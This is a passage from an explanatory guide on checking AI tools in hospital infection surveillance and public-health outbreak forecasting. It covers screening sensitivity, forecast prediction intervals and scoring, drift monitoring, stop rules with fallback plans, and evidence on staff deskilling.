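The last method raised about 45 fewer false alarms than GPT-4o alone. The rules may not explain the reduction, since they made almost no difference when GPT-4o read whole notes. Specificity improved when software first picked out the passages most likely to mention symptoms. Even then, GPT-4o made some errors, such as attributing back pain to a urinary infection when the patient had a broken vertebra.

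The researchers then rechecked the cases where this system and the staff disagreed. They found that 32 of the system's 41 apparent false alarms did meet the definition, and that 8 of the 29 infections it had apparently missed did not. The corrected total was 315 infections, of which the system had found 294 (93%) and the staff 283 (90%). Nobody rechecked the cases where the system and the staff agreed, so mistakes they shared went uncorrected, and both percentages are probably somewhat high.

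A nurse who disagrees with the software should check the surveillance definition before recording a false alarm. Having colleagues classify the same charts independently and then discuss their differences also helps. Castillo, Totten and Pisney describe a validation exercise at the University of Colorado Hospital that aimed to make staff more consistent with one another.

### How many charts a screening tool leaves to read

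In the largest of these studies, *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini on the notes from 5,299 operations at Stanford to look for infections after surgery. The model flagged all 146 infections that staff had found (100% sensitivity) and 1,576 operations without an infection (69.4% specificity). The researchers report a 66% reduction in manual screening, but their counts (1,722 charts to read instead of 5,299) give 67.5%.

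Suppose another hospital performs 1,000 operations, 20 of which lead to an infection, and gets the same sensitivity and specificity:

| Invented population | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 20 | 300 | 320 |
| Cleared by the software | 0 | 680 | 680 |

The nurse reads 320 charts instead of 1,000 to find 20 infections. That is 16 charts for each infection, so she should expect most flags to be false. In a sample of 50 false alarms at Stanford, the common causes were harmless collections of fluid, bloody or clear discharge from the wound, and operations to treat an infection that already existed. She can check for these causes first.

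The zero in the bottom row needs more caution, because a tool that misses none of 146 infections could still have a true miss rate of about 2%, by the rule given earlier for tests without a miss. In this hospital, that would be one missed infection per 2,500 operations. If the hospital ran its own test and the tool caught all 20 infections, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, or nearly three missed infections per 1,000 operations. A report of "100% sensitivity" should always include the number of infections and the interval.

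An interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Stanford's staff had searched for infections with the help of a filter in the record system, so any infection that the filter missed would probably be absent from the 146. Nobody knows whether the language model would have caught it. Because they used the filter, staff were also not reading all 5,299 charts, and Miranti and colleagues acknowledge that the real saving may be smaller.

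Two staff members who used the tool called it an "extra set of eyes" and felt more confident that "a no is really a no". The evidence partly supports this confidence, but a hospital needs its own way to check the charts the software clears.

### Three ways to divide the work

Hospitals can combine software and nurses in three main ways.

| Workflow | What the nurse reads | Error she is least likely to notice |
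|---|---|---|
| AI clears negatives, nurses review the rest | Flagged charts | An infection in a cleared chart |
| Rules decide, the model extracts facts | The extracted facts and their sources | A symptom that the model did not find |
| Nurses review everything with AI summaries | A summary of every chart | A fact missing from the summary |

When an AI system rules out charts and nurses review only the rest, sensitivity matters most, because a false alarm takes some of a nurse's time, but an infection in a ruled-out chart goes unnoticed. *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (van der Werff, van Rooden and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system that makes the final decision without human review needs high specificity, since no nurse will remove its false alarms. The paper reports no agreed threshold for either measure. Nordman and colleagues consider 90% sensitivity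 too low for surveillance, even though their system outperformed the staff on the corrected count.

The main advantage of using rules to classify cases is that the nurse can see why a case counted. A value of 80,000 will not meet a threshold of 100,000, and if the model has misread a symptom, she can correct that one fact and rerun the rule. But someone has to keep the rules current. CDC (2026) changed several definitions in January and lengthened the window for bone infections from seven days to 21, so software with the old window would wrongly clear some cases that now count. The hospital should rerun a set of known cases each January, whichever workflow it uses.

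AI summaries may save as much time as screening does. In the study by Basnet and colleagues, a review with AI took 5 to 7 minutes per chart, compared with 20 to 25 by hand. At those speeds, reviewing all 1,000 charts with summaries would take about 83 to 117 hours, and reading the 320 flagged charts in full would take 107 to 133. This comparison is rough because the times come from charts about heart devices, and it is unclear how much checking against the original notes they include. A nurse who reads only the summary will tend to miss whatever it leaves out, so she should at least confirm the four facts in the chart.

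Rules work best for urinary and bloodstream infections, which are defined mostly by numbers and dates, with a nurse deciding any question about the source. Surgical infections are harder to reduce to rules because a clinician's diagnosis is one of the criteria. Screening makes sense for them if the hospital has tested the tool on enough infections. A hospital with too few infections for such a test would be safer with summaries, since a nurse still sees something from every chart.

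These judgements come from separate studies, none of which compared all three workflows on the same patients. Most of the models tested are at least a generation old, so a hospital should expect different error rates from a current model.

### Sampling the charts that the software clears

Suppose the software in the surgical example misses two infections among the 680 charts it clears. If the nurse reads a random 50 of those charts, she has only a 14% chance of finding at least one of the infections. Even if she reads 100 and finds nothing, the 680 could still contain as many as 18 infections, almost as many as the flagged charts. A small random sample can expose a serious fault, such as a ward whose notes never reach the software, but it can't confirm that the software rarely misses infections.

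Sampling is more useful when the nurse combines the results over time. If the nurse reads 50 random cleared charts every month and finds no infections in a year, probably fewer than 0.5% of cleared charts, or about three in 680, have an infection.

Nurses can also read every cleared chart that has a warning sign in data the software did not use. The Stanford tool read only notes, so a positive wound culture in the laboratory system is independent evidence. A second operation or an unplanned return to hospital is another reason to look. If 60 of the 680 charts have such a sign, reading those 60 is likely to find more missed infections than reading a random 60. The hospital still needs the random sample because some infections will leave no warning sign. It should record the two sets of results separately, because treating the targeted charts as typical would make the software's miss rate look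 too high.

To check software that detects urinary infections, hospitals can adapt a method that government auditors use. Under CDC's *2025 NHSN CAUTI MRAT Instructions* (2025), the reviewer starts from a selected positive urine culture, works through the definition and, if the case does not qualify, records "no UTI" with the reason. A hospital can likewise choose charts from the laboratory's list of positive urine cultures, without looking at the software's labels. The reviewer should not see the labels either. Including some charts that the software flagged keeps her from assuming that every chart is negative.

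When a nurse finds a missed infection, she should record which of the four checks failed, or whether the software never received the relevant fact. If three misses have the same cause, it should be corrected and earlier charts searched, because the software has probably made the same mistake on patients outside the sample.

### Tracing outbreaks inside a hospital

Infection-control nurses also investigate how an infection spread from one patient to another within a hospital. Genome sequencing can show that several patients carry nearly identical bacteria, but someone still has to work out what those patients had in common.

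Sundermann, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence enhances genomic surveillance in healthcare outbreak investigations*, tested an algorithm at a hospital in Pittsburgh. It compares the rooms, procedures and staff of infected patients with those of other patients, and ranks the exposures that best explain the outbreak. They ran it on 172 past outbreaks involving 476 patients. Investigators had found a likely route of infection for 292 patients, and the algorithm agreed for 223 of them (76%).

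It also suggested 37 routes that the investigators had missed. In one outbreak, five patients on different units had all seen the same member of staff before they became infected. That person could have spread the infection, but the hospital had records of more than 13,000 staff and nearly 15,000 billing codes, so some infected patients will share an exposure by chance. The study did not confirm the new routes, for example by finding the bacteria on equipment.

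The algorithm missed transmission routes for 69 patients, often for reasons a nurse can anticipate. Of these patients, 27 had caught the infection at another facility and 18 had an exposure with no billing code. In 20 cases, an infected patient had contaminated a room or piece of equipment that the next patient used. A nurse should treat a suggested route as a lead, and check that each patient's exposure came before their infection and that the exposure was less common among uninfected patients. If the algorithm finds no route, the nurse still has to ask about other hospitals, unbilled care and who occupied the room before.

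## How health departments can check outbreak alerts and epidemic forecasts

An epidemiologist at a health department monitors infections across a whole city or state. Nobody could read every patient's chart, so she uses software that produces outbreak alerts and forecasts. An alert means that something unusual may be happening now, while a forecast estimates the number of cases or hospital admissions in the coming weeks. She can investigate an alert within hours or days, but she can't check a forecast until the week it covers, so she has to judge it by how accurate earlier forecasts were.

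### How alert systems find a signal

Some systems scan news and online posts in many languages for mentions of disease, group duplicate reports and rank the results. Others count clinic and emergency visits by symptom. Laboratories also measure viral genetic material in wastewater, including traces from people who never see a doctor. Heavy rain can dilute these samples, and the amount of virus doesn't show how many people are ill.

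A common rule for clinic visits compares today's count with the average of seven recent days. It skips the two days just before today so that a new outbreak doesn't raise the average. The software raises an alert if today's count is more than three standard deviations above that average.

Suppose a department applies this rule to 500 counts a day, such as ten symptoms in each of 50 counties. If it knew each count's true average and variation, and the counts followed a bell curve, chance would produce less than one false alert a day. But seven days of data give only a rough estimate of normal variation, which raises the false-alert rate from 0.13% to about 1.5%, or nearly eight false alerts a day. Requiring two high days in a row would remove many of them but delay every true alert by a day.

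### Verifying an alert

A fast alert is of little use if nobody recognises its importance. HealthMap, a Boston Children's Hospital system that scans online reports, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 30, 2019. The Associated Press later reported that the system had rated the alert only three out of five for seriousness, and that HealthMap's researchers took days to realise how important it was.

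An epidemiologist can work through these checks:

1. Look for a change in the data, such as a new clinic, a backlog of old records or a different diagnosis code.
2. See whether the patients have something in common, such as their age, school or neighbourhood.
3. Trace news reports to their origin, because 40 articles may all repeat one.
4. Compare the signal with a separate source, such as laboratory tests or wastewater.
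5. Call the clinic or local health authority, and ask for samples if the cause is still unclear.

As with smoke cameras, a health department should measure lead time from the alert to when the department would have learned of the outbreak anyway. Its records should also include outbreaks the system missed.

### How Google Flu Trends failed

In 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. CDC's own figures took a week or two to arrive. Google's engineers compared 50 million common searches with past CDC data and chose the 45 whose combined volume matched it best.

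Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and Google revised it. In the 2012–13 season, the revised version overestimated flu, at one point by more than double CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

With 50 million candidate search terms and only a few flu seasons of data, some terms will match the data by coincidence, perhaps because they are popular in winter. Healthy people also search for flu when it is in the news. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related terms and possible diagnoses, which probably led people to search for flu more often. The link between searching and being ill had therefore changed, but the model still used the old one. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

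Lazer and colleagues found that projecting CDC's older figures forward was more accurate than Flu Trends, and that combining the two was better still. Search data can therefore help as one input among several. Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation* reported that adding emergency visits to a Carnegie Mellon University flu forecasting model helped more than adding Google searches or wastewater data.

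### What a prediction interval promises

A forecast should come with a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the outcome a stated share of the time. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), updated on November 13, predicted 8,300 to 34,400 flu admissions nationwide in the week ending November 28. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, so a hospital that planned for the middle could be badly short of beds.

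Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast's intervals. For 95% intervals, it should be 95%. Lower coverage means the forecasts are overconfident, and higher coverage means the intervals are wider than necessary. The intervals were too wide for flu in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), where 99.6% of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

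Coverage alone is easy to achieve with very wide intervals. Forecasters therefore also use the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026) describes as the sum of a penalty for width and penalties for predicting too little or too much. Lower scores are better:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,(u_k-l_k) + d_k\right]\right)$$

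Here *y* is the outcome, *m* is the median forecast, and *K* is the number of intervals. Interval *k* runs from *l<sub>k</sub>* to *u<sub>k</sub>*, and *α<sub>k</sub>* is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. *d<sub>k</sub>* is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the outcome is inside.

These two invented forecasts of weekly admissions have the same median:

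| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 200 | 200 |
| 50% interval | 190–210 | 170–230 |
| 95% interval | 170–230 | 110–290 |
| WIS if 205 people are admitted | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| WIS if 300 people are admitted | 86.6 | 59.8 |

For the narrow forecast and 300 admissions, the calculation is (50 + 5 + 90 + 1.5 + 70) / 2.5 = 86.6. The narrow forecast does better in an ordinary week and much worse in a surge. If surges like this occurred in more than about one week in six, the wide forecast would have the better average.

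### How the forecast hubs have performed

A forecast hub collects predictions from many teams in the same format and combines them into an ensemble. CDC's flu hub, FluSight, takes the median of the teams' forecasts. It compares this ensemble with a baseline that repeats last week's number and bases its prediction intervals on past weekly changes.

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared the two over three seasons. These are the results for states and territories:

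| Season | Ensemble WIS | Baseline WIS | Ensemble 95% coverage | Baseline 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 81.2% | 67.8% |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 91.4% | 77.8% |

The ensemble scored 25% to 40% better than the baseline, but its intervals were too narrow every season. It also did better than most of its component models. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, it beat 27 of 28 models, while nine models did worse than the baseline. The COVID-19 hub's ensemble had the best score of any entry in 2024–25, according to Delphi's *season summary 2025*, although most teams' intervals were again too narrow.

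A planner who can't tell in advance which weighting will work is safer using the plain median of the teams' forecasts than giving more weight to teams that have recently done well. Frutos and colleagues found that at least one such weighted ensemble beat the median each season, but it was not always the same one. For national forecasts in 2022–23, an average weighted by the previous six weeks' results scored 9,301, which was worse than both the plain median (2,590) and the baseline (3,716).

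Forecasts also become less reliable further ahead. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that in 2022–23 the ensemble's 95% prediction intervals contained the observed value 86% of the time for forecasts one week ahead and 78% of the time for forecasts four weeks ahead.

### Why forecasts fail at turning points

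Coverage can fall far below these averages in the weeks when planners most need help. In the ensemble's worst week of 2022–23, its 95% intervals contained the outcome in 29% of jurisdictions for forecasts one week ahead and only 15%, or about eight of 52, for those four weeks ahead. If a state runs short of beds in such a week, its neighbours may be short too, so it shouldn't count on borrowing theirs.

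Mathis and colleagues report that ensembles tend to predict too few admissions when numbers are rising steeply and too many when they are falling steeply. One reason is that teams disagree about when the peak will come, so combining their forecasts smooths out the peak. In 2024–25, Delphi's scores at the flu peak were about twice as bad as before or after it, mainly because its models predicted the decline far too early. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) improved the COVID-19 hub's ensemble by 5% to 20% with an adjustment for epidemic peaks, but much of the problem remains.

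COVID-19 case forecasts failed more seriously. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of them. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the 95% intervals contained the actual case count less than 50% of the time. CDC stopped publishing the forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the intervals missed the outcome in most places, even one week ahead. Forecasts of deaths were better, probably because reported cases gave an early sign of them. Case forecasts would give planners the most warning, but they are also the hardest to make because cases have no equally clear early sign.

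### Whether machine learning does better

Machine-learning models have been among the best and the worst entries. The one model that beat the FluSight ensemble in 2023–24 combined machine learning with a statistical method. But *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best across ten seasons. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning in the earlier seasons, when teams forecast doctor visits, but neither type was consistently better once teams forecast hospital admissions.

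A highly ranked forecasting model can still give unreliable intervals. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which adapts a technique from image generation. Influpaint ranked near the bottom of FluSight in 2023–24 and among the top models in 2024–25, yet its 90% intervals contained only 52.6% of outcomes. A health department that chose it for its rank and planned for the top of its interval would often have been unprepared.

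Some comparisons outside the live hubs favour machine learning more strongly. In *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025), a neural network's 95% intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes, compared with about 69% and 70% for two of the COVID-19 hub's ensembles. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that 14 forecasting methods produced with AI beat the hub's ensemble. That test covered 52 jurisdictions but only three forecast dates, so a single unusual month could explain the result. Developers who test a model on a past wave can also adjust it until it does well, whereas hub teams must submit forecasts before the outcome is known. A health department should therefore give more weight to results from live seasons.

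### Late and revised reports

The most recent counts are usually incomplete, which can make a growing epidemic look as if it has peaked. Suppose true weekly admissions are 500, 600 and 720, a rise of 20% a week, but only 80% of the latest week's admissions have been reported. The latest count is then 576, a fall of 4%. A model that continues this trend will predict 553 admissions next week, whereas the true trend would give 864. The model's prediction interval may also be too narrow if its developers tested it on corrected data, because that test leaves out the error caused by missing reports.

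Forecasters still work with incomplete data. When CDC published its November 2026 forecast, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week, both nationally and in 30 states. Delphi found that one of its flu models would have scored about 20% better in 2024–25 if it had run on the later, revised data. Most of the gain would have come before and during the peak.

Revisions don't explain every failure. Lopez and colleagues reached essentially the same results when they left out weeks with revised case counts. In 2022–23, when the flu ensemble did badly in November, 83% of revisions to state figures were smaller than 10 admissions.

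An epidemiologist can check what share of hospitals has reported and compare this week with last week using only the hospitals that reported in both. Dividing 576 by 0.8 gives the right answer here only because the missing hospitals are assumed to resemble the rest. The department should also save each week's data as they first appeared, so it can test a model on what was known at the time.

### What to do when coverage falls short

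When more outcomes than expected fall outside the forecast intervals, a planner should first check whether chance could explain it. Among 20 forecasts with 95% intervals, one miss is normal. Five or more would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the forecasts were independent. But forecasts for neighbouring states or overlapping weeks tend to miss together, so five misses from a single week are weaker evidence of a problem than five spread over a year.

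If the intervals are too narrow, the planner can widen them using past errors. For each earlier forecast, she divides the distance between the median and the outcome by the distance between the median and the end of the interval on the same side. A result above 1 means the outcome fell outside the interval. If the largest of 20 results is 1.8, and the new forecast has a median of 400 admissions and an interval of 300 to 520, multiplying both distances from the median by 1.8 gives an interval of 220 to 616. She would then plan for up to 616 admissions. Like conformal prediction, this works only if the coming weeks resemble the earlier ones. Errors from a quiet summer will not make the interval wide enough for a winter surge, so she should include errors from past surges.

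She can also use a forecast that looks fewer weeks ahead. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* notes that accuracy generally falls quickly beyond a month, and the FluSight results show a decline even within four weeks. If hiring temporary nurses takes three weeks, a one-week forecast comes too late to decide whether to hire them, but the hospital could reserve them now and confirm them when the shorter forecast arrives.

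Returning to a simple baseline makes sense when a model has recently done worse than the baseline on the same places and weeks. It is a poor way to correct the FluSight ensemble's narrow intervals, because the baseline's intervals contained the actual outcome even less often in all three seasons. For COVID-19 cases, however, Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, but only because its intervals were wider. It still predicted no change, so a planner who used it in a surge would need to plan for the top of its range.

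None of these corrections is dependable when numbers start to change quickly. Lopez and colleagues advise using forecasts alongside other indicators, such as current cases, admissions and deaths. A hospital can also agree in advance on a trigger that doesn't depend on the forecast. For example, it could open an extra ward once flu patients fill 90% of the beds set aside for them.

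## Recording decisions, monitoring performance and withdrawing a system

An epidemiologist can correct a forecast's intervals only if somebody saved earlier forecasts and compared them with what happened. Physicians, dispatchers and infection-control nurses likewise need a record of which AI outputs they accepted or rejected and what happened afterward. Without one, a site can't tell whether its staff are using a system well or whether a system that passed its first tests still works.

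### What to write down

A useful record has five entries. These examples are invented:

| Entry | Physician | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, before seeing the output | Pneumonia, with a 2% chance of a clot | Dust, judging from the image alone |
| Output, any flag and the software version | 8% risk of a clot, no flag, version 4.2 | Smoke, flagged for a blurred lens, version 2.0 |
| Final decision | Ordered a scan | Closed the alert |
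| Reason | An operation two weeks ago that she had missed | A second camera showed a truck on a dirt road |
| Later outcome | The scan showed a clot | Nobody reported a fire there in the next 24 hours |

Recording a first judgement takes time, so a site can ask for it in, say, one case out of ten. Software should choose those cases at random, because operators would tend to choose the memorable ones.

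The outcome is the hardest entry to complete. If the physician rejects the system's suggestion of a clot and orders no scan, she may never learn whether she was right. A hospital that counts only scanned patients will miss most of the cases where physicians wrongly rejected the advice. It can reduce this problem by following up a random sample of unscanned patients, for example by checking after 30 days whether they came back with a clot.

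### Why an override rate is not enough

Many sites will find it easier to count overrides, the cases in which an operator rejects the output. The count doesn't show whether operators were right to reject it. Suppose two nurses each review 200 records where the software's label, "infection" or "no infection", contradicts their first judgement, and the label is right in 150.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
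|---|---|---|
| Labels overridden | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Right labels accepted | 135 of 150 (90%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Final answers correct | 180 of 200 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Both nurses override 30% of the labels, but only nurse A can tell correct labels from incorrect ones. Nurse B would do better to accept every label, which would give her 150 correct answers. A manager who set a target for overrides would treat the two nurses the same.

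Estimating the two acceptance rates requires a fair number of wrong outputs. If a nurse has accepted three of ten wrong labels, her true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Combining a whole department's records therefore makes more sense than ranking its members.

A change in the override rate is a useful warning. If the rate falls from 30% to 10% in a month, either the system has improved or staff have stopped checking its output, and the reasons recorded for overrides may show which. Those reasons can also help identify what needs fixing. If eight overrides in a week cite an out-of-date medication list, the problem is probably in the data feed.

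### Signs that a system is getting worse

Drift is a change over time in the cases, the records or the system that alters how well the system performs. Some signs appear within days, while others depend on outcomes that are known only much later.

| What to watch | When a change shows | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or missing test results | Within days | Whether the outputs have become less accurate |
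| Number of alerts | Within days | Whether the extra alerts are true |
| Calibration | After outcomes are known | Why the scores no longer match |
| Missed cases | Weeks or months later | Whether the problem has already ended |

To check an input, software can compare its recent values with those from the local trial. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{trial}}(x) - F_{\text{now}}(x)\right|$$

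*F*(*x*) is the share of cases with a value of *x* or less. If 30% of patients in the trial were 50 or younger and 45% are now, *D* is at least 0.15. A site that tests 50 inputs every month at the usual 5% significance level should expect two or three false warnings a month. It can divide the 5% by 50 to make such warnings rare, though it will then miss some smaller changes.

Alerts are easy to count, but a change in their number can have more than one cause. In the earlier example, unit A had 116 alerts per 1,000 records, and 2% of records had infections. If alerts rise to 180, either infections have risen from 2% to 10% of records or specificity has fallen from 90% to about 83%. Reading 30 of the new alerts would soon show which explanation is closer.

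Calibration can deteriorate more than the ranking of patients. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* examined software that predicts which children an emergency department will admit. Without retraining, the software's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its calibration error nearly quadrupled. After 2022, the unretrained software increasingly underestimated the risk for children with high scores. Weekly retraining kept the AUROC at 0.838 in 2024, and monthly retraining worked about as well overall.

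Outcome figures also arrive late. An infection can count against a pacemaker procedure for 90 days afterwards, so the figures for October are incomplete until the end of January.

### A decline after a change of diagnosis codes

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) traced one decline to its cause. The study used the published input lists of two commercial sepsis models, from Epic and Dascena, to build similar models. It trained them on public intensive-care records and tested them on later years. The AUROC of one model with Epic's inputs fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, which is close to guessing.

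A major cause of the drop in AUROC was US hospitals' switch from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10 in 2015. The models had learned from codes that hospitals stopped using. When the researchers retrained the models without diagnosis codes, the drop shrank by 0.15. Models with Dascena's inputs, which were more stable, lost only 0.02 to 0.05.

These results don't measure the decline of either commercial product, and they leave out any retraining a hospital might have done. *AI Gone Astray* also found that intensive-care staff had changed how they sampled for microbiology tests, which delayed the recorded onset of sepsis in the last years. Drift can therefore affect the reference standard as well as the model.

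*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* also supports this explanation. It trained models of heart failure and stroke risk on patient data up to 2013. The models' AUROC fell gradually at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015, when the codes changed. A monitor that counted familiar codes would have shown the problem in the first week.

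A decline in performance may be too small for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

Not every model's performance declines over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals, and their AUROCs hardly changed over several years. But the researchers evaluated predictions at the end of each hospital stay, so early warnings could have become less accurate without affecting the AUROCs. A stable model may not need a fixed retraining schedule, but the site has to monitor the model to know that it is stable.

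Software updates can also cause a sudden change. An update to the AI system may change its scores, and an update to the laboratory's software may rename a field that the system reads. The site should log the date of every update and run a fixed set of old cases before and after each one. If the results on the old cases change, the new version is responsible. If they stay the same but performance on current patients has fallen, the site should look for the cause in the patients and the records.

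### When acting on an alert makes it look false

Outcomes can also mislead a site because staff act on alerts. Suppose software predicts which patients on a ward will need intensive care within a day. Of 1,000 patients, 50 would need it without extra treatment, and the software flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Staff treat all 100 early, which keeps 30 of the 40 out of intensive care.

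| Invented example | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by intensive care | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Intensive-care patients who had an alert | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The software is equally good in both columns, but its measured performance is much worse when staff use it well. A hospital that looked only at these figures might withdraw a system that was preventing 30 transfers. A model retrained on the same records would rate patients like those 30 as low risk.

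Once people act on a system's output, a prediction is harder to check than a detection. A crew that puts out a small fire has seen the fire, so the alert still counts as true. If a danger forecast leads an agency to close a forest and no fire starts, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the closure worked.

A hospital can ask reviewers to read a sample of records up to the moment of the alert and judge whether the patient needed attention then. It can also introduce the system on different wards at different times and compare how many patients on each ward need intensive care. If clinicians are unsure whether an alert helps, an ethics committee might let the hospital hide it for some randomly chosen patients. Results from a silent trial, run before staff could react to the alerts, remain a useful baseline.

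### Stop rules and a fallback

Before anything goes wrong, a site should decide what would make it stop using a system. Otherwise, the people who bought the system will have to judge each bad result under pressure, when they have reasons to explain it away.

*AEGIS*, a proposed method for overseeing medical AI that developers keep updating, sets such limits in advance. In a demonstration on public sepsis records, it rejected any update whose sensitivity on a fixed test set fell below 65%. It sent an update to clinicians for review if sensitivity was below 66% or specificity was below 60%. A separate score for changes in the inputs raised an alarm at 0.90. These values illustrate the method and are not recommendations for patients. The sensitivity limits for review and rejection are only one percentage point apart, which would amount to three patients in a test set containing 300 patients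 with sepsis.

Limits should allow for chance. Suppose a system caught 80% of cases in its local trial, and the site checks how many it catches in each new group of 20 confirmed cases:

| Result in 20 cases | Chance if the system still catches 80% | Chance if it now catches 60% | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer caught | 3% | 58% | Review the missed cases within days |
| 10 or fewer caught | 0.3% | 24% | Switch the system off |

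If the site stopped the system whenever it caught 12 or fewer, the site would have about a one-in-three chance of stopping a sound system at least once in 12 groups. A review does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown, so the limit for starting a review can be looser.

Some faults justify stopping the system at once, without first counting cases. Examples are laboratory results that no longer reach the software, an untested update, or a serious error that staff could not have caught. The rules should name a person on every shift who can switch the system off without waiting for a committee. They can also allow a shutdown limited to a single ward or camera, and should state which tests the system must pass before it returns to use.

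Switching the system off is safe only if staff can manage without it. In the earlier surgical example, the nurse read 320 flagged charts instead of 1,000. At 20 to 25 minutes per chart, reading all 1,000 would take roughly 230 to 280 hours more. Unless the hospital can find those hours, its fallback plan has to specify which charts to read first, perhaps those with positive wound cultures.

The site should rehearse the fallback on ordinary days. A dispatch centre could work one shift a month without smoke alerts, using phone calls, lookouts and live camera images, while a supervisor watches the alerts in case the team misses a fire. The rehearsal will show whether people still have the right phone numbers and passwords, and it can also show whether they still spot fires as well as they used to.

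### Whether people lose skills they stop using

Scientific American cites a survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The main measure is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

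*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using it.

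| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| When researchers tested the doctors again | While they still used AI on other days | After the AI had been removed |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 30.0% |

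The fall of six percentage points in Poland is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after, so something else may have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season and the mix of patients among the possible explanations.

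Another figure raises the same doubt. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is lower than their rate before they had AI. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less thorough even with help. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change measurably.

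The Norwegian study followed the same doctors through all three phases, but it can't rule out a modest loss of skill. The experienced doctors' detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, and given the statistical uncertainty, the true rate could be as low as about 23%. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve, from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because three doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. These doctors also gained up to two years' experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

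Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was real but temporary, fading once doctors stop using AI. Another possible explanation is that the two studies measured different things. If doctors who are used to AI miss more small growths, that would show up in the Polish study's measure but not in the Norwegian study's. Neither study tested these explanations.

The Polish study's design is closer to a hospital losing its software for a day, and the Norwegian study's is closer to a hospital withdrawing it for good. Together they give some reason to worry about a short outage but show little sign of a large, lasting loss after permanent withdrawal. Other evidence varies in quality. Pedersen and colleagues report that a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline over three years, though doctors may have improved during that time for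 other reasons.

The Polish doctors continued to work without AI on some days, and their detection still fell. Regular practice may therefore not be enough to protect a skill. A hospital should measure how well its staff perform on days without AI. These studies did not cover fire managers or infection-control nurses, so fire agencies and infection-control teams should measure their own staff's performance without AI during rehearsals.

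### The legal risk of disagreeing with an AI system

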